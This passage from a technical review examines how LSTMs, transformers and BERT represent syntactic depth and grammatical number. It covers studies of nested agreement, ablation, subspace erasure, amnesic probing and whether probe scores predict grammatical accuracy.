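If so few units can carry a subject's number over a distance, the network should do poorly when it has to track two subjects at once before reaching their verbs. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* tests this prediction with an Italian LSTM of the same size. The researchers first confirmed that this network also stores number in very few units. They trained 19 more networks from different random starting points and removed units from all 20, starting with the most important. For plural subjects followed by a singular noun, average accuracy fell to chance after they removed only two units.

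They then compared four kinds of sentence, shown here in English translation.

| | Second subject next to its verb | Second subject separated from its verb |
|---|---|---|
| One clause after the other | *The son says that the boy loves* | *The son says that the friend next to the boy knows* |
| One clause inside the other | *The son that the boy observes avoids* | *The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids* |

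The verb for *son* comes before the second subject in the top row and after it in the bottom row. The researchers generated 4,096 sentences of each kind, with singular and plural nouns in every combination. They also asked 61 Italian speakers to read such sentences one word at a time and report any violations.

The network made almost no errors on sentences in the top row. Its main number unit stored the first subject's number, returned to baseline after the first verb and then stored the second subject's number. When one clause was inside the other, the network still did better than chance on the outer verb, *avoids*. It also did better than chance on the inner verb when that verb came right after its subject, as in *the boy observes*, but it made many more errors there.

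The network failed on the bottom-right sentence. When *son* and *girl* differed in number, it got the inner verb, *loves*, wrong more than half the time. It usually gave this verb the number of the outer subject, the number its long-distance units were storing. The human readers also found inner verbs harder than outer ones, but on this verb they stayed just above chance (p = 0.028).

A network with a perfect count of open phrases could still make this error. The count would show that two subjects still need verbs, but not which of them is plural. To keep track of that, the network would have to store the grammatical number of each subject in order, as a stack does. The failure is therefore evidence against a full stack of subjects, but it doesn't show whether the network tracks depth. The researchers did not look for syntax units in the Italian network, so we can only infer that a unit like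 1150 controls its gates.

Deeply nested sentences are rare in ordinary text, but that doesn't seem to fully explain why the network never learned to handle them. Lakretz and colleagues trained six types of recurrent network on an artificial grammar with plenty of nesting. All six generalized to longer distances between subject and verb, but none, including those with a built-in stack, reliably handled deeper nesting than in training. *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (2021) reports that transformers also have trouble with nesting.

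### Why removing one direction is not enough

Researchers often follow up a probe with single-direction ablation. They take the probe's direction, scaled to a unit vector $w$, and remove it from the hidden state at each step:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w$$

Researchers then let the network continue running. The size of the drop in performance supposedly shows whether the network needs the information.

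Jiang objects that the ablation usually leaves the information in place. He removed the probe's direction from small networks of five designs, trained on three tasks including reporting bracket depth, and then fitted a new probe to what was left. In 58 of 60 cases, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's. For the transformers trained on depth, probe accuracy was 1.000 both before and after the removal.

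This undermines both conclusions. Suppose a vector contains depth twice, $h = (y, y)$, and the ablation deletes only the copy that the probe uses. If the rest of the network also uses that copy, performance collapses, even though depth can still be read from the other one. If the network uses the other copy, performance doesn't change, even though depth may be essential to the task. On the bracket task, the ablation reduced the accuracy of Jiang's networks by nearly a third but didn't reduce the accuracy of the new probes.

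Single-direction ablation still measures how much a network depends on one direction. Jiang found that this dependence can be low where the probe is most accurate. He fine-tuned a Mamba model with 130 million parameters to report depth. The probe was most accurate after the last layer, at 99.0 percent, but removing its direction there reduced the model's above-chance accuracy by less than 1 percent. The same operation four layers earlier reduced it by 46 percent.

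### Removing a whole subspace

Subspace erasure tries to remove every direction from which a linear probe could read depth. Jiang's version works as follows.

1. Fit a linear probe for depth on the vectors at one layer.
2. Remove the probe's direction from all the vectors.
3. Fit a new probe to what remains and remove its direction too. Repeat until no probe beats chance or 100 directions are gone.
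4. Remove all the collected directions at that layer while the network runs, and measure how much accuracy it loses.
5. Remove the same number of random directions instead, and compare the losses.

The last step is necessary because deleting many directions can damage a network whatever they contain. Jiang reports each loss as a share of the accuracy above chance:

$$\text{relative loss} = \frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before} - \text{chance}}$$

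The table gives the results for networks trained to report bracket depth. Their vectors have 128 components, and chance accuracy is 0.09.

| Design | Relative loss, 32 probe directions | Relative loss, 32 random directions | New probe's accuracy after 100 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| Mamba | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| GRU | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| LSTM | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.42 |

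The erasure was incomplete in every design. Even after 100 of the LSTM's 128 directions were removed, a new probe was right 42 percent of the time, compared with the 24 percent possible from position alone. Removing 100 random directions was also very destructive, causing a relative loss of 0.63, compared with 0.86 for the probe directions. Jiang therefore recommends comparing the designs at 32 directions.

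Removing 32 probe directions hurts the LSTM and Mamba about equally. Removing 32 random directions hardly affects Mamba but hurts the LSTM half as much as removing the probe directions does. The LSTM's raw accuracy falls from over 99 percent to about 48 percent without the probe directions and to about 74 percent without the random ones. Much of its loss may therefore come from deleting any quarter of the vector, rather than from deleting depth information.

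The difference between the two losses is 0.29 for the LSTM, 0.53 for Mamba and 0.79 for the transformer. The LSTM's random loss also varied widely across its four training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.22. Jiang therefore makes a weaker claim for the LSTM and the GRU than for the other designs.

We can learn little about the context vector from the LSTM result. Jiang removes directions from the stream that passes from one layer to the next, so the count in the layer's own context vector can continue unchanged. The experiment tests whether later layers need the depth information they receive at that point. We already know that these networks compute depth, because they learned to output it, but we don't know this about a language model.

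After an incomplete erasure that removed 100 directions, the LSTM was right only about 22 percent of the time, while a new probe was right 42 percent of the time. The gap is wider on another of Jiang's tasks, in which the network outputs whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. There, the LSTM lost 97 percent of its above-chance accuracy, but a new probe was still right 86 percent of the time. Removing random directions did not reduce accuracy. The LSTM therefore relied on the particular directions that were erased and could not use the information that remained elsewhere.

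In one Mamba network trained on the odd-or-even task, however, erasing 23 directions brought the probe down to chance without reducing the network's accuracy. The information may have survived in a form that linear probes can't read.

### Phrase boundaries in a language model

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed testing whether a model uses a property by erasing it and comparing the effect with random controls. They applied this test to BERT and measured how well the model predicted words from its final vectors. The properties they erased included phrase starts and phrase ends, which together determine depth.

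A linear probe identified phrase starts with 85 percent accuracy and phrase ends with 83 percent, compared with about 59 percent for always giving the more common answer. Erasing either property raised word-prediction accuracy slightly, from 94.0 percent to 94.2 and 94.3. Erasing parts of speech lowered it to 61.9 percent, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7.

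These figures are for words that were visible in BERT's input. When BERT predicted masked words, as in its training, erasing phrase starts lowered its score by 0.8 points and erasing phrase ends lowered it by 1.5, compared with less than half a point for random directions. So phrase boundaries are easy to read from the final vectors, but BERT makes little use of them at that stage. Elazar and colleagues suggest that it may use them in earlier layers.

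### Choosing better directions

Repeated probing is a clumsy way to erase information. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, compared it with two alternatives on BERT. In one test, they erased information about which of 41 labels describes a word's relation to the word it depends on.

| Method | Directions removed | Word-prediction accuracy | With as many random directions removed |
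|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 94.1% | – |
| Repeated probing | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |

Repeated probing removed so much that removing random directions did even more harm, so the result can't show whether BERT uses the labels. The other two methods also lowered a new probe's accuracy almost to that of always guessing the most common label, but did far less collateral damage. Their results show that BERT uses the labels.

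Mean projection takes the average vector for one label and the average for all the others, and removes the direction of their difference. The vector $h = (y, y)$ shows why this works better than removing the direction a probe uses. A probe can read $y$ from one component alone, and removing that axis leaves the other copy intact. Both components increase with $y$, so the averages differ along the diagonal, and removing the diagonal deletes both copies.

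When the target is a single number such as depth, one direction is enough to defeat every linear regression. Let $v$ be the vector of covariances between each component of $h$ and the depth $y$, and remove the direction $w = v / \lVert v \rVert$. The new covariances are

$$\mathrm{Cov}(h', y) = v - (w \cdot v)\,w = v - v = 0$$

Removing $v$ leaves no component correlated with depth, so a linear regression can do no better than predict the average depth. The weights of a fitted regression usually point in a different direction from $v$, because they also compensate for correlations between components. Removing the direction of the weights instead can therefore leave depth readable.

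This experiment would require few resources on an LSTM language model. You could remove the covariance direction for depth from the context vector at each word, fit a new regression to confirm that depth is gone, and then measure agreement and next-word prediction. Removing random directions with similar variance would be the control. Depth could still survive in a nonlinear form, but the experiment would come much closer to testing whether the network needs depth than anything done so far on these LSTMs.

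### What this means for the syntax units

Lakretz and colleagues removed units rather than a probe direction, and their comparison with 1,000 random sets of units provides one of the controls Jiang asks for. But they did not refit the depth regression after switching off the syntax units. Most of the 1,300 units were still active, so a new regression could probably have recovered much of the depth information.

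Their p-values therefore support the claim that agreement depends on the syntax units, but not that it depends on depth, because the same units may also do other things. For example, unit 1150 helps the regression predict depth, but it contributes to agreement by signaling that the subject's verb has not yet appeared. Jiang's critique applies less to the evidence about the unit's connections, because that evidence doesn't assume that an ablation removed some piece of information.

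For grammatical number, Lakretz and colleagues trained a classifier on the network's activity at the subject, leaving out the key units, 776 and 988, and then applied it to the following words. It identified the subject's number correctly for a few words, but when the next noun arrived, it gave that noun's number instead. The other units therefore encoded number, but not in a form that could support agreement across another noun. The same analysis for depth would show whether the remaining units keep an accurate count through a long subject or only reflect the last few words.

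### Whether probe scores predict grammatical behavior

If networks use the syntax that probes find, those with higher probe scores might make fewer grammatical errors. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this on 32 transformers with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of probe, including Hewitt and Manning's, to recover dependency trees. They measured grammatical errors with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67,000 sentence pairs such as *Many girls insulted themselves* and *Many girls insulted herself*. A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

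None of the three probe scores significantly predicted a model's overall accuracy on BLiMP. The correlation was about 0.28 (p = 0.12) for Hewitt and Manning's probe and practically zero for a probe that identifies which word each word depends on. With 32 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be significant, so a weak relationship remains possible.

Subject-verb agreement, which should depend heavily on syntax, showed no significant relationship either. Two of the probes did predict accuracy on reflexive pronouns such as *themselves*. But Agarwal and colleagues' control probe, trained on similarities between word meanings, predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, so an isolated correlation may mean little.

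The researchers also compared the probe's and the model's results on individual sentences in four of the hardest test sets, two of them on agreement. For agreement, they checked whether the probe linked the subject to its verb and whether the model preferred the right verb form for the same sentence. In three of the four sets, for most models, one succeeded and the other failed on 40 to 60 percent of sentences, which is around the 50 percent expected from two unrelated coin flips.

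Agarwal and colleagues' result shows that probe scores are a poor guide to which model has the better grammar, but it doesn't show that the models ignore syntax. A model could use syntactic information that these probes read poorly, or several models could store the same information and differ in how well they use it. Agarwal and colleagues did not intervene on the models, so they can't distinguish between these possibilities.

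*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), a review of 337 articles on syntax in transformers, reaches a similar conclusion. Of the 147 studies that used probes, 85 percent recovered syntactic information. The success rate was similar for every kind of grammatical phenomenon, but the models' actual performance varied considerably from one phenomenon to another. Graichen and colleagues take this mismatch as further evidence that a successful probe does not reliably show that a model uses the information. Only 19 percent of the studies used interventions.

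Both papers cover only transformers, and Graichen and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to recurrent networks. A probe can read information that a network doesn't use, whatever the architecture, but how much this matters in practice could differ. A transformer can go back to earlier words, while an LSTM has only what its vectors retain. An LSTM may therefore be more likely to use the information it preserves over a long stretch, though this is a guess.

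The 20 Italian LSTMs from the nested-agreement study would be good for testing whether the networks with the best depth scores make the fewest agreement errors. They have the same design and training text, and the researchers have already measured their errors. Someone would still need to build a set of Italian sentences labeled for depth and fit the same regression to each network.
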